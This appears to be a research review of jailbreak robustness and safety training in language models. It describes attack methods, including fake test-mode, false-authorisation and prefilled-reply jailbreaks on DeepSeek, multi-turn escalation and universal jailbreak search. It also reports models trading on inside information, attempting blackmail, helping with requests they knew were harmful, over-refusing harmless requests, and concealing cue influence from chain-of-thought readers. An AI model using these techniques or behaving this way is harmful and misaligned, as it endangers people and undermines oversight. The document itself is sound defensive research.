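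A model also has more chances to fail in five attempts than in one, which is the problem Chouldechova and colleagues found with attack success rates. To check whether this explained the extra failures, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording five times to two of the models, at the least random setting. Almost all of DeepSeek's repeated answers differed in their text, but neither model gave any new harmful answers. The extra failures therefore came from the wording. Chance would probably add more failures in ordinary use, where outputs are more random.

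Rewording also made the models refuse harmless requests. Depending on the model, it caused new refusals for 6% to 18% of 250 harmless requests from XSTest and new harmful answers for 5% to 13% of the harmful requests. A possible explanation is that wording slightly raises or lowers the model's internal harm score, so requests near the threshold can flip in either direction. But the two sets of requests cover different topics, so the similar rates are only weak evidence for this.

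The alternative wordings were also less varied than they look, because three of the four relied on the same Chinese translation tools. According to a judge model, the indirect version kept the harmful purpose only 82% of the time, which probably explains part of its low rates.

### When a request becomes more specific

A model may change its decision because the new wording hides the purpose, or it may understand the purpose and still respond differently. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these explanations in *Recoverability-Controlled Safety Miscalibration in Large Language Models*, using a test called RiskCueBench. The test presents each of 120 high-risk purposes in four versions, which are either abstract or set in a concrete context, with or without an explicit mention of the risk. None of the versions contains practical details that would help someone do harm.

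The researchers first had each model describe a prompt's purpose, then separately had it answer the prompt as usual. Their main analysis included only pairs of prompt versions where the model had correctly identified the purpose of both.

Across 25 models, adding a concrete context lowered the refusal rate by 17.5 percentage points and raised the rate of unsafe cooperation by 10.7 points. The increase in unsafe cooperation narrowly missed significance in one analysis and was clearly significant in another. Mentioning the risk explicitly had no clear effect, which is surprising if models mainly react to alarming words. The pattern resembles the behaviour of the reasoning models that identified a request as harmful and helped anyway, and it is more consistent with competing objectives than with mismatched generalisation.

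However, the effect on refusals shrank to 6.4 points and became inconclusive when the researchers kept only the pairs where the model had recovered every part of the request. Incomplete understanding may therefore explain much of the effect. Also, a model that can describe a request's purpose when asked may not work it out when it is just answering the request.

Adding context also changes more than the wording, because a realistic setting can make a legitimate purpose more likely. The labels are fairly uncertain too. In a check of 400 responses, chosen to include many borderline cases, human reviewers agreed with the labels for unsafe cooperation 77% of the time. Individual models also varied widely around the average. Gemma's safety score fell by 2.3 points on a 0-to-4 scale, while DeepSeek's and GLM's scores changed relatively little.

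### Public prompts and newly written ones

Many safety tests use public prompts, which can end up in a model's training data. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model might refuse a test prompt because it has learned that prompt, without being any better at recognising harm elsewhere.

In *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, Young (2025) tested ten guard models on 1,300 public prompts and 145 newly written ones. Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but its accuracy fell to 33.8% on the new ones. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, which Young describes as the best generalisation.

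These accuracy figures can mislead, because about 62% of the public prompts were harmful, compared with 93% of the new ones. A guard model that lets nearly everything through will score worse on the new set even if it is just as good at spotting harm. The study's totals allow an estimate of the share of harmful prompts each model caught. The estimates for new prompts are ranges because the totals don't show how each model handled the ten harmless ones.

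| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Harmful prompts caught, public | Harmful prompts caught, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–45% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | about 22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

The first two models became much worse at catching harmful prompts. LlamaGuard's accuracy fell by 26 points, but it caught about a fifth of the harmful prompts in both sets, so the fall comes almost entirely from the different mix of harmful and harmless prompts. Granite-Guardian was consistent but weak. It caught about half of the harmful prompts in both sets and also flagged about a third of all harmless prompts.

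Contamination could explain the large drops, but so could a difference in the kind of prompt. Many of the new prompts use a professional cover story. In one example, the user claims to work for a vendor and asks how to get access to the vendor database. A real vendor could send the same message, so the request is ambiguous, and a guard model that lets it through has not clearly made a mistake. Young acknowledges that the results can't prove contamination. A better test would use new prompts of the same kind and difficulty as the public ones.

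The five-version experiment comes closer to this. Its requests came from public collections, so if the models had only memorised refusals to the published wording, the paraphrases should have drawn out more harmful answers. They drew out slightly fewer from four of the five models. Memorised wording therefore can't be the main reason for the models' refusals, but they may have trained on many similar requests, so broader contamination remains possible.

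Contamination might also make a model look less safe than it is. A well-known test from 2024 puts a model under pressure to trade on inside information. In a January 2026 experiment with 200 rewordings of this test, Llama 3.3 traded on the information in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in about 1% with shorter versions. Qwen 3 did so in about 30% of runs with slightly shorter versions, but never with much shorter ones. Claude Sonnet 4 refused in every run.

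The published prompt may lead to more violations because the model has read about the test and continues the story, much as Kutasov and colleagues proposed for Claude's attempts at blackmail. But rewordings of about the same length also led to more violations, so the prompt's length, or the amount of pressure it contains, may matter more than whether the model has seen it before.

### Consistency training

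A model may refuse a plain request but answer the same request inside a role-play story. Consistency training uses the model's own refusal of the plain request as the training example for the role-play version. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) tests this method on such jailbreaks and on sycophancy, which means agreeing with a user who is wrong. The paper treats both as cases where irrelevant text changes the model's answer.

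They compared two variants. In bias-augmented consistency training (BCT), the original model first answers the plain prompt. The researchers then fine-tune it to give the same answer, y, to the wrapped prompt, by minimising

−log p_θ(y | wrapped prompt)

Activation consistency training (ACT) acts on the network's internal activity and ignores the answer. It minimises

average of ‖ h_θ(wrapped prompt) − h_θ₀(plain prompt) ‖²

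where h is the activity at a given layer and token, θ₀ stands for the original parameters, and the average covers all layers and the tokens that the two prompts share at the end. ACT therefore tries to put the model in the state it would have been in without the wrapper. An earlier check suggested that this could work. When the researchers copied the internal activity from plain questions into a small Gemma model as it read the versions with a user's wrong opinion, it avoided sycophancy 86% of the time, up from 49%.

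For jailbreaks, they trained on about 830 to 1,330 cases in which the model had refused the plain request but answered the wrapped one. On one test set, BCT reduced the attack success rate against Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The two variants worked about equally well against sycophancy but differed on jailbreaks:

| Training for Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attack success rate | Harmless requests answered | d′ |
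|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% | 1.5 |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.3 |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% | 2.2 |

(The first two columns of figures are averages over two test sets each, so the d′ values, calculated from them, are rough.)

BCT separated harmful from harmless requests better than ACT, but after BCT the model refused about a quarter of harmless requests that looked harmful. The researchers suggest adding harmless examples to the training, which is standard practice. They left such examples out to compare the methods in isolation.

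It is less clear that consistency itself caused the gains. Fine-tuning on refusals written by an older model worked better than BCT in some jailbreak tests and worse in others, so any training that pairs wrapped requests with good refusals may provide much of the benefit. BCT's main advantage could be practical, since its examples always match the model's current rules and abilities. The jailbreak tests also mixed familiar and unfamiliar wrappers, so the overall rates don't show how well the training carries over to new ones.

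A later sycophancy experiment tested this kind of transfer more directly. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) trained two open models on questions that came with an argument for a wrong answer, then tested them on five other kinds of misleading cue. After BCT, the Llama model followed the new cues less often on average, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b did not, mainly because it became more likely to follow a cue spread over several messages.

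BCT also taught both models to mention the cue less often, even when the cue had changed their answer. This happens because the target answer comes from a prompt without the cue. Someone reading the chain of thought would then be less likely to notice the cue's influence.

Imran and colleagues propose matching only how often the model follows the cue. Their reward for each answer is

r = −(p − p_ref) · (T − p)

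where p is the share of answers that choose the suggested option when the cue is present, p_ref is the share without the cue, and T is 1 if this answer chooses that option and 0 if it doesn't. If p = 0.40 and p_ref = 0.05, an answer that follows the cue earns −0.35 × 0.60 = −0.21, and one that resists it earns 0.35 × 0.40 = 0.14. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model mentions the cue.

This method reduced the influence of the new cues on both models. Both mostly kept mentioning the cues, though gpt-oss-20b mentioned the kind used in training less often. The method needed 64 questions, compared with 2,048 for BCT, but used far more computation per question because the model answered each version 128 times.

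Consistency training teaches a model to make the same decision on a reworded request as it already makes on the plain one, while broad safety training aims to improve the decision itself, including in situations the developers didn't foresee. Consistency training therefore can't help when the model's answer to the plain request is wrong. It could even make the model consistently unsafe, which is why Irpan and colleagues trained only on cases where the model had refused the plain request.

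A developer using consistency training must also know which text is irrelevant. The model should ignore a role-play framing around a request for bomb instructions, but it should consider a patient's age when answering a question about paracetamol. Training it to ignore details like age would make it worse at handling underspecified prompts. Irpan and colleagues recognise this risk and found only a small effect on instruction following, but they didn't test for it exhaustively. A developer could use broad training to teach the right decision and consistency training to stop known tricks from changing it, although neither paper tests this combination.

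### Languages left out of training

Translation is a useful test of transfer because it can change every word of a request and keep the meaning. Results in English are a poor guide to results in other languages. *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) found that Olmo-3.1-32B gave no harmful answers to 200 English requests but gave harmful answers to 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama-3.3-70B gave harmful answers more often in English (13.0%) than in other languages (5.3%).

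To produce training data in many languages, the researchers replaced the harmful words in English requests with labelled blanks, translated the rest, and filled in the blanks in each language. They also filled the blanks with innocent words to make harmless requests of the same form. They fine-tuned smaller models on this data in 44 languages, then trained them to prefer good responses to bad ones. The tests used requests from a different source and included 16 languages that were not in this training.

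| Model | Attack success, trained languages | Attack success, languages left out | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus-8B | 10.2% → 1.1% | 11.0% → 2.3% | 10.3% → 6.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.0% → 2.0% | 16.0% → 2.1% | 4.5% → 5.3% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 24.3% → 2.8% | 15.1% → 3.3% | 2.7% → 19.8% |

The safety training carried over almost completely to languages it didn't include. Some of these, such as Bosnian and Catalan, are closely related to languages used in the training. Basque and Georgian are not, but Apertus improved about as much in them. In Hausa, however, its attack success rate fell only from 11.1% to 6.9%. Many of these languages were probably included in the models' pretraining data, so the result shows that safety training can carry over to languages a model has already partly learned.

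The last column shows that the three models improved in different ways. Across all the languages other than English, d′ rose from about 2.5 to 3.7 for Apertus and from 2.7 to 3.7 for Llama, so both became better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones. For Olmo, it stayed at about 2.7. Olmo's large drop in harmful answers therefore looks like greater caution, which carried over to the new languages just as well as better judgement did. (Safety experts who reviewed a sample agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so some of these refusals may be reasonable.)

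This training was still fairly narrow, because it taught models to refuse or answer particular kinds of request, but it transferred well across languages. Similarly, OpenAI's o1-mini resisted jailbreaks in other languages equally well with or without non-English safety data. Safety training can therefore transfer widely between languages without teaching general traits or principles.

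## Attackers who adapt to the model

Most of these tests used wordings the researchers chose in advance. A real attacker can read the refusal, change the prompt and try again. Only one version has to work, and the attacker can then reuse it on other requests or share it.

A fixed list of test prompts can miss the danger from adaptive attackers even when the list is a fair sample. Suppose that 2% of the ways to disguise a harmful request get past a model. A test with ten random disguises will include none of the working ones about 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰ ≈ 0.82), and the model will get a perfect score. An attacker who keeps trying will succeed after about 50 attempts on average. Feedback can shorten the search because each reply helps the attacker decide what to change. Automated attacks such as PAIR use feedback this way without human effort.

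### FAR.AI's search for universal jailbreaks

In July 2026, FAR.AI, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, compared four leading commercial models in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026). The team collected 67 attack techniques, including fictional framings, false claims of authority, text encodings and scripted follow-up messages. These can form more than 100 million combinations, of which the team tried 1,000 random ones and 500 that an experienced tester had put together.

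The 360 harmful requests covered five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. A combination counted as a universal jailbreak if it drew useful harmful answers to at least 75% of the 72 requests in any one domain. The table includes the estimated cost of finding such a jailbreak by random search. The lower limit for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

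| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | more than $14,000 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |

The costs assume that the attacker already has FAR.AI's tools, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what a real attack would cost.

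The counts for Gemini and Grok are probably too low, because the automatic judge missed 24% of the real successes among 600 responses that the team checked by hand. At that rate, a jailbreak that worked on every request would score only about 76%, just above the threshold.

The zeros for Claude and GPT are good news, but many jailbreaks could remain undiscovered. If 0.3% of the 100 million combinations worked, there would be 300,000 jailbreaks, yet a random sample of 1,000 combinations would still contain none about 5% of the time (0.997¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The expert's 500 failed attempts make such a high share less likely, but they don't rule it out.

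FAR.AI also left out adaptive attacks because running them at this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be particularly effective against the most robust models. The comparison therefore sets a minimum standard for resisting attackers who don't adapt, and FAR.AI calls the leaderboard "a floor, not a clean bill of health".

Experience with other models can partly substitute for adapting to the target model. The expert chose techniques that tend to work on most models and didn't tailor them to any of the four tested. This raised the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks from 1.8% to 46% for Gemini and from 6.3% to 77% for Grok. The expert's attacks were most successful in the same domains as the random ones (a correlation of 0.93), so they seem to have exploited the same weaknesses more efficiently.

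Fixing one weakness may leave others in place. Ten of the expert's combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological threats against the older Grok 4.3, but none were against Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3, or more. This looks more like a fix for biological threats than a general improvement in judgement.

The test included no harmless requests, so it can't show how much of a model's resistance comes from caution. This matters especially for Claude Fable because Anthropic expected its classifiers to block some harmless uses of Fable 5.1.

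### DeepSeek-V4-Pro

FAR.AI had tested DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese model with freely downloadable parameters, two months earlier. The model gave no harmful answers to direct requests for help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and terrorism. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, then tried three kinds of manipulation. They told the model that it was in an unrestricted test mode, told it that the user had special authorisation, or wrote the start of its reply so that it seemed to have already judged the request safe.

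All three attacks succeeded 98% to 100% of the time in every domain. The researchers spent between 15 minutes and two and a half hours on each. The quickest reused, unchanged, a public jailbreak for an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public jailbreaks to be less effective, because developers usually patch them.

Published tests can give very different impressions of the same model. The cloud company Ubicloud gave DeepSeek-V4-Pro 93.5 out of 100 for resistance to jailbreaks, using part of a standard benchmark. In the other test, an old public jailbreak succeeded every time. The two tests used different requests and scoring, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but a company choosing a model based on the 93.5 score would be unlikely to expect that result.

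DeepSeek's perfect record on direct requests was therefore incidental robustness, since it depended on the requests being direct. This isn't evidence against broad safety training in particular, because outsiders don't know how much of DeepSeek's training was broad.

### Attacks over several messages

An attacker can also adapt within a conversation, by reframing a request after a refusal or by starting with an innocent request and escalating. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, May 2026) compared such attacks with single-message attacks on 15 closed models. Conley and Chang work for Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need protection.

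The ranges in the last row come from SiliconANGLE's *Cisco report finds no closed frontier AI model is safe from multi-turn* (2026), and the exact figures for Amazon's Nova 2 Lite come from the news site DIGIT. The other figures come from Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds*.

| Model | Attack success, one message | Attack success, several messages |
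|---|---|---|
| Claude models | low single digits | 11% to 16% |
| GPT-5.4 | about 3% | nearly 25% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | about 18% | 73% |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% |
| All 15 models | 2.2% to 64.9% | 7.9% to 88.3% |

Single-message tests would have ranked these models in the wrong order for resistance to attacks over several messages. For eight of the 15 models, the success rates of the two kinds of attack differed by more than 15 percentage points. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the same researchers had found in 2025 that open models were two to ten times as vulnerable to attacks over several messages as to single-message attacks.

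Part of the increase may come from the attacker having more attempts. If GPT-5.4 had an independent 3% chance of failing on each of five messages, it would fail at least once in 14% of conversations (1 − 0.97⁵). For Gemini 3 Pro, with an 18% chance on each message, the figure would be 63%. On this rough calculation, extra attempts could account for more than half of GPT-5.4's rate and most of Gemini's, and adaptation would explain the rest. But a model that has refused a request once may well refuse it again, in which case extra attempts would account for less and adaptation for more.

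An attacker who can send several messages can stop after one, so the ability to continue can't make an attack less effective. The result for Nova 2 Lite therefore shows that the two tests differed in more than the number of messages allowed, probably in their requests or opening messages. Cisco's figures support its claim that none of these models is safe from a persistent attacker, but the gap between the columns is a poor measure of how much persistence helps.

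An average can also hide which attacks benefit from a longer conversation. *APort Vault* (2026) tested whether AI agents would make unauthorized payments. Attacks using forged transaction data succeeded once in 2,184 attempts with a single message and 112 times in 2,183 with several. Other kinds of attack gained little or nothing from the extra messages. False claims of authority, for example, succeeded 5 times in 18,885 attempts with one message and 13 times in 17,666 with several. The test covers only payments, but it suggests that developers should examine each kind of attack separately before concluding that a model is weak in long conversations.

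Cisco's most informative comparison is between Grok 4.1 Fast with its reasoning mode off and on. With reasoning off, the model had the highest failure rate in the study, 88%. Switching it on roughly halved that rate. If the setting changed nothing else, such as the filters around the model, the same safety training was much more effective when the model could reason before answering. This fits the experiments on training models to reason about safety, although reasoning could also have helped here by making the model better at following a long conversation.

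### Separating the model from its filters

Companies often surround a model with filters that check the user's prompt, the model's answer or both. A jailbreak that gets a harmful answer from the finished product has got past the model and every filter. If the product blocks the attack, that doesn't by itself show which of them worked.

Suppose one company's model gives harmful answers to 20% of attacks and its filter misses 5% of those answers. Another company's model gives harmful answers to only 2% of attacks, but its filter misses half of them. Both products fail 1% of the time:

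0.20 × 0.05 = 0.02 × 0.50 = 0.01

The second company's safety training may be far better, but a test of the finished products would not reveal it.

FAR.AI's leaderboard has this limitation, because the team tested each model through its maker's own service, with any filters in place. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest results to more than a year of work on layered defences, and note that Anthropic and OpenAI both introduced them in 2025. Claude's and GPT's resistance is therefore weak evidence about their training. The results for Grok and Gemini are stronger evidence, since their training failed along with any filters they had. Amy Chang of Cisco told Help Net Security that filters reduce the risk without eliminating it.

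Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, describes its Safety Index in *Toward a safer future* (December 2026). The index covers 56 models and combines four public tests with a new test of common manipulations. It distinguishes refusals by the model from blocks by the service. Models score higher for refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones, with more weight on the refusals. The index covers only harms that nearly everyone condemns, and the company plans to add more sophisticated attacks in later versions.

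Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their makers' services and runs open models on its own computers without safety filters. This is a sensible way to compare what an attacker would face, but it means a closed model may rank above an open one because of its filters.

Counting blocks and refusals separately only partly solves the problem, because nobody learns how the model would have responded to the prompts a filter blocked. The prompts that do reach the model may be the less obvious ones, so its refusal rate can't be compared directly with that of a model that received every prompt.

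Even a ranking without filters couldn't isolate the effect of safety training, because the models would still differ in size, pretraining and reasoning ability. Isolating it requires equally persistent attacks on two versions of the same model that differ only in their safety training. Kim and colleagues came close when they used PAIR to attack two versions of a model, one trained with TARS and one with imitation alone, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters. No such comparison exists for the commercial models in these rankings.

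### A mathematical limit

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, an attacker may need only a few sentences to bring back bad behaviour that training has made extremely rare.

They treat the text a model produces as a mixture of two sources:

P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

P₋ is a part of the model that behaves badly, P₊ is a part that behaves well, and α is the weight of the bad part before any prompt. In this account, safety training reduces α but never to zero.

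A prompt changes the weights in the same way that evidence changes the odds between two hypotheses. After a prompt s, the odds of the bad part against the good part are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

The odds rise if the prompt contains text that is much more probable under the bad part than under the good part. A harmful persona prompt might work this way, by making the rest of the conversation look as if a different character wrote it.

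The proof also assumes that the two parts are distinguishable. On average, each new sentence written by the bad part must raise log(P₋/P₊) by more than a fixed amount β, however long the prompt already is. The bad part must also keep behaving badly after any prompt. If so, a prompt exists that makes the whole model behave almost as badly as its bad part, and its length in sentences need be no more than about

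(1/β) · (log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4)

where ε is how close the model's average behaviour has to come to the bad part's level, on a scale from −1 to 1.

Because α appears inside a logarithm, making the bad part a thousand times rarer adds only log(1000)/β ≈ 6.9/β sentences to the bound. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β lies between 5 and 20 for the Llama models they studied, which gives an increase of 0.35 to 1.4 sentences. For example, if β = 5, ε = 0.1 and log(1/α) = 18, the bad part starts with a weight of about one in 66 million and the bound is 4.3 sentences. If training reduces that weight to one in 66 billion, the bound rises to only 5.7 sentences.

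This training would greatly benefit ordinary users, because the model would misbehave a thousand times less often, but an attacker would need only one or two more sentences. Having the model write 1,000 answers and choosing the best would raise the bound by the same 6.9/β. In a conversation, the attacker needs more text in total because the model's own good replies counteract the attack, but the proof still guarantees that enough text will succeed.

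Safety training could lower the bound. Wolf and colleagues estimated that β was about five times higher for a Llama 2 chat model than for the same model before its safety training. They suggest that this training may make bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt. They present this as a conjecture because they measured β for only two behaviours. If β rises fivefold, the bound falls unless the sum of the logarithms also rises at least fivefold.

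### How well the assumptions fit real models

Wolf and colleagues tested the theory on the Llama 2 chat model with 13 billion parameters. They could not extract the model's bad part, so they fine-tuned a copy to express an undesirable trait and used sentences from the copy as prompts for the original. The original began to behave like the copy after about three sentences, close to the number implied by the fitted values of α and β. Adding an instruction to behave well delayed the change by about one sentence.

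This is good evidence that the mechanism can work, but the test was mild. The traits included disagreeable behaviour and opposition to immigration, and getting a model to express an attitude for a sentence is easier than getting it to write several pages of accurate instructions for a weapon. The proof also covers only the next sentence.

The proof's most questionable assumption is that part of the model stays bad whatever the prompt. Any model's output can be divided into better and worse parts, but nothing guarantees that the worse part will remain bad or that β will stay above zero as the prompt gets longer. A model might learn to recover from bad text, a possibility Liu and colleagues tested by inserting a message that went against the model's values. If it recovered reliably after any amount of such text, the proof would no longer apply. Broad safety training could therefore escape the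 limit if it changed how the model responds to bad text as well as how often it behaves badly unprompted. No experiment has shown that it does so against every prompt.

The proof also gives little indication of how hard it is for an attacker to find the right prompt. An attacker can fine-tune a copy of an open model to behave badly, as the researchers did, but attacking a closed model requires trial and error or adapting a prompt that worked elsewhere. The bound covers only the model, and a separate filter might easily detect the prompts in the proof because they consist of text that a well-behaved model would be unlikely to write.

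The theorem gives a reason to doubt that a low rate of bad behaviour in ordinary use will protect a model from manipulation. But it doesn't show that Claude Fable 5 has a universal jailbreak, let alone one that costs a little over $14,000.

### Harmful answers behind a refusal

Researchers can measure something similar to α in open models, because they can see the probability of every possible next token. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) uses these probabilities to estimate how likely a model is to give a harmful response when its most likely response is a refusal.

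For each prompt, the researchers follow the most likely next tokens for eight steps, with at most two options at each step. This produces up to 2⁸ = 256 possible beginnings of an answer. Another model labels each beginning as harmful or safe, and the researchers add up the probabilities of the harmful ones to get what they call harmful reachability.

The researchers tested four small models on 100 harmful requests. None of the models' most likely answers was harmful. They then put the requests into 18 known jailbreak templates and recorded each request's highest reachability. The last column, calculated from the averages, shows roughly how much the templates multiplied the odds of a harmful beginning.

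| Model | Plain request | Most effective of 18 templates | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.004 | 0.906 | about 2,400 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.004 | 0.907 | about 2,400 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.211 | 0.782 | about 13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.002 | 0.144 | about 84 |

On plain requests, Mistral was about 50 times as likely as the Qwen models to begin a harmful answer, a difference that an attack success rate of zero had hidden. Yet the Qwen models were more vulnerable than Mistral once the templates were added. Their probability of beginning a harmful answer was almost the same as Llama's on plain requests, where both were low, but far higher than Llama's with the templates. In terms of the theory, a small α did not protect the Qwen models, because the templates shifted their behaviour so strongly. This is only an analogy, since Kapoor and colleagues did not measure β or separate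 the models into good and bad parts.

The measure also has some practical value. When the researchers generated 100 full answers to each of 540 prompts, prompts with higher reachability produced harmful answers more often, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.73 depending on the model. But eight tokens are often too few to show whether an answer will be harmful, because a model could start to agree and then refuse, or do the opposite. Those tokens also cover the part of the answer that Qi and colleagues found ordinary safety training changes most.

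Kapoor and colleagues also used reachability to guide an automated attack that tries up to 12 prompts per request and develops the most promising ones. The usual version of this attack, which relies on a judge model's scores, succeeded in 57% of runs against Llama, and the version guided by reachability did about as well. The two often succeeded on different runs, so at least one of them succeeded in 78%. A developer who tested Llama with only the usual version would have missed more than a quarter of the failures that the two found together.

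## Whether something other than safety training explains the gains

OpenAI's trait-trained model behaved better than its baseline on most tests, but it also became better at science and programming, and OpenAI's controls don't fully separate the two changes. A model might resist manipulated prompts because it reasons better, because it thinks for longer before answering, or because it recognises that it is being tested. Better reasoning and longer thinking would still protect people once the model is in use, but good behaviour that depends on recognising a test might not.

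### Practice with trick questions

If general reasoning skill explains the gains, training that skill without any safety content should also make a model harder to manipulate. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with trick questions based on posts from a Chinese internet forum. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. A model may recommend walking because the distance is short, without accounting for the fact that the car has to be there. The researchers reasoned that a disguised harmful request is similar, because its innocent wording draws attention away from its purpose.

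They trained three open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 72,000 of these questions. The method uses two copies of the same model. The teacher copy sees a hint that explains the trap, while the student copy sees only the question and writes an answer. Training then moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's by minimising

½ · KL( q ‖ p ) + ½ · KL( p ‖ q )

at each token, where q stands for the teacher's probabilities for the next token and p for the student's. The student learns to spot the trap without the hint, and the training has no separate goal of refusing anything.

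For comparison, the team gave the same models ordinary safety training on about 5,000 examples. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were harmless requests on sensitive subjects with helpful answers. None came from the source data's explicit jailbreak categories. The table shows averages over the three models. The three safety test columns show the share of harmful requests or conversations in which a guard model labelled an answer unsafe or controversial.

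| Training | WildJailbreak | Strata-Sword | SafeDialBench | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7% | 44.0% | 61.3% | 4.3% |
| Trick questions | 61.0% | 40.0% | 57.3% | 2.8% |
| Safety examples | 74.0% | 30.4% | 55.7% | 6.9% |
| Trick questions, then safety examples | 55.7% | 19.7% | 48.7% | 8.5% |

Averaged over the three safety tests, the trick questions lowered the rate of bad answers by 9.2 points and the safety examples by 8.7, though there were 14 times as many trick questions. The trick questions helped most with the disguised requests in WildJailbreak, while the safety examples helped most on Strata-Sword, where 200 of the 700 requests are direct and therefore closer to the safety examples.

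The two kinds of training also had different effects on harmless requests. Combining the WildJailbreak rates with the refusals of harmless requests gives a d′ of about 0.85 both before training and after the safety examples alone, compared with 1.6 after the trick questions alone. On this test, the safety examples seem to have made the models more cautious, while the trick questions improved their judgement. (The estimate is rough, because the change in refusals of harmless requests after the trick questions amounts to 32 refusals against 21, out of 750.)

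This looks like strong support for the rival explanation, but the training did include some safety content. The researchers classed 681 of the questions (0.95%) as safety-related and did not repeat the training without them. They also acknowledge that reference answers and hints may have contained safety advice. Even such a small share could matter, since 50 safety examples made a large difference in Yong and Bach's experiment, although those examples dealt with plainly harmful requests. Wang and colleagues also trained each version only once and did not try the same method on ordinary questions, so the method itself may explain some of the gains.

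The benefit may also be smaller for models with more thorough safety training. The team combined the trick questions with SInternal, a method that teaches a model to check answers for safety and then applies reinforcement learning. The average rate of bad answers fell from 17.40% with SInternal alone to 15.05%, but only because the DeepSeek model's rate fell from 34.2% to 26.3%. The average for the two Qwen models rose slightly, from 9.0% to 9.4%.

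Better general reasoning is unlikely to explain the gains. After training on the trick questions, average scores in mathematics, science and coding fell by about 1.5 points in two of the models and hardly changed in the third. Other researchers had found that training on harmless mathematics and coding can make a model much less safe, so the kind of reasoning a model is trained on evidently affects its safety.

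Better evidence comes from the models' reasoning. A judge model compared the version trained on safety examples alone with the version trained on both safety examples and trick questions. The two versions were about equally likely to work out what a disguised request was asking for, but the version with both kinds of training was 14 to 16 points more likely to apply a safety rule before it began planning a harmful answer. This is surprising, because the method was meant to teach models to see through disguises. It suggests that the trick questions mainly helped the models act on a danger they could already recognise, which fits competing objectives better than mismatched generalisation.

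Wang and colleagues also derived a limit on how far a disguise can move the model's internal representation of a request. In simplified form, it is

movement ≤ ρ · ( a · cos α + L · sin α )

where ρ is the size of the change in wording or framing, and α is the angle between that change and the kinds of change in the trick questions. The term a shrinks as the model gets better at trick questions, and L measures its sensitivity to changes unlike any in the training. At α = 0, practice with trick questions gives full protection against the disguise, in the sense that a perfect score would imply no movement at all. At 90 degrees, it guarantees nothing. The researchers measured none of these quantities, but the formula implies that even this training should depend on overlap, in the type of trick if not in the subject.

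### Longer thinking before an answer

A model that reasons for longer might detect a trick it would otherwise miss. Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (2025) by varying how much o1-preview and o1-mini reasoned before answering. The models had ordinary safety training but no training against the attacks in the study.

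Some of the tasks had one clearly correct response. In one, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore an inserted message meant to change the answer. In another, it had to answer a question using a web page that contained planted instructions. More thinking usually reduced the attack success rate towards zero. In a few cases, a little extra thinking first made the attack more successful, probably because the model needed some reasoning to follow the attacker's instructions at all.

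For requests for harmful help, the model's resistance to a fixed set of 35 known jailbreaks rose almost steadily with thinking time. But an automated attacker that could revise its prompt up to 25 times succeeded within a few attempts, however long the model thought. It often did so by removing any sign of a harmful purpose. In one example, it turned a question about hiding dangerous plans into a general question about online privacy.

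A useful answer to the general question could help someone with the original aim without breaking OpenAI's rules. Zaremba and colleagues therefore blame a mismatch between the scoring and the rules more than a failure of the model. The model also can't recover information missing from the prompt by thinking longer.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of thinking, without knowing which level they faced. They found 20 successful prompts at each level, and the researchers then tried each prompt at the other levels.

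| Measure | Level 1 (least thinking) | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 (most thinking) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average attempts per successful attack | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
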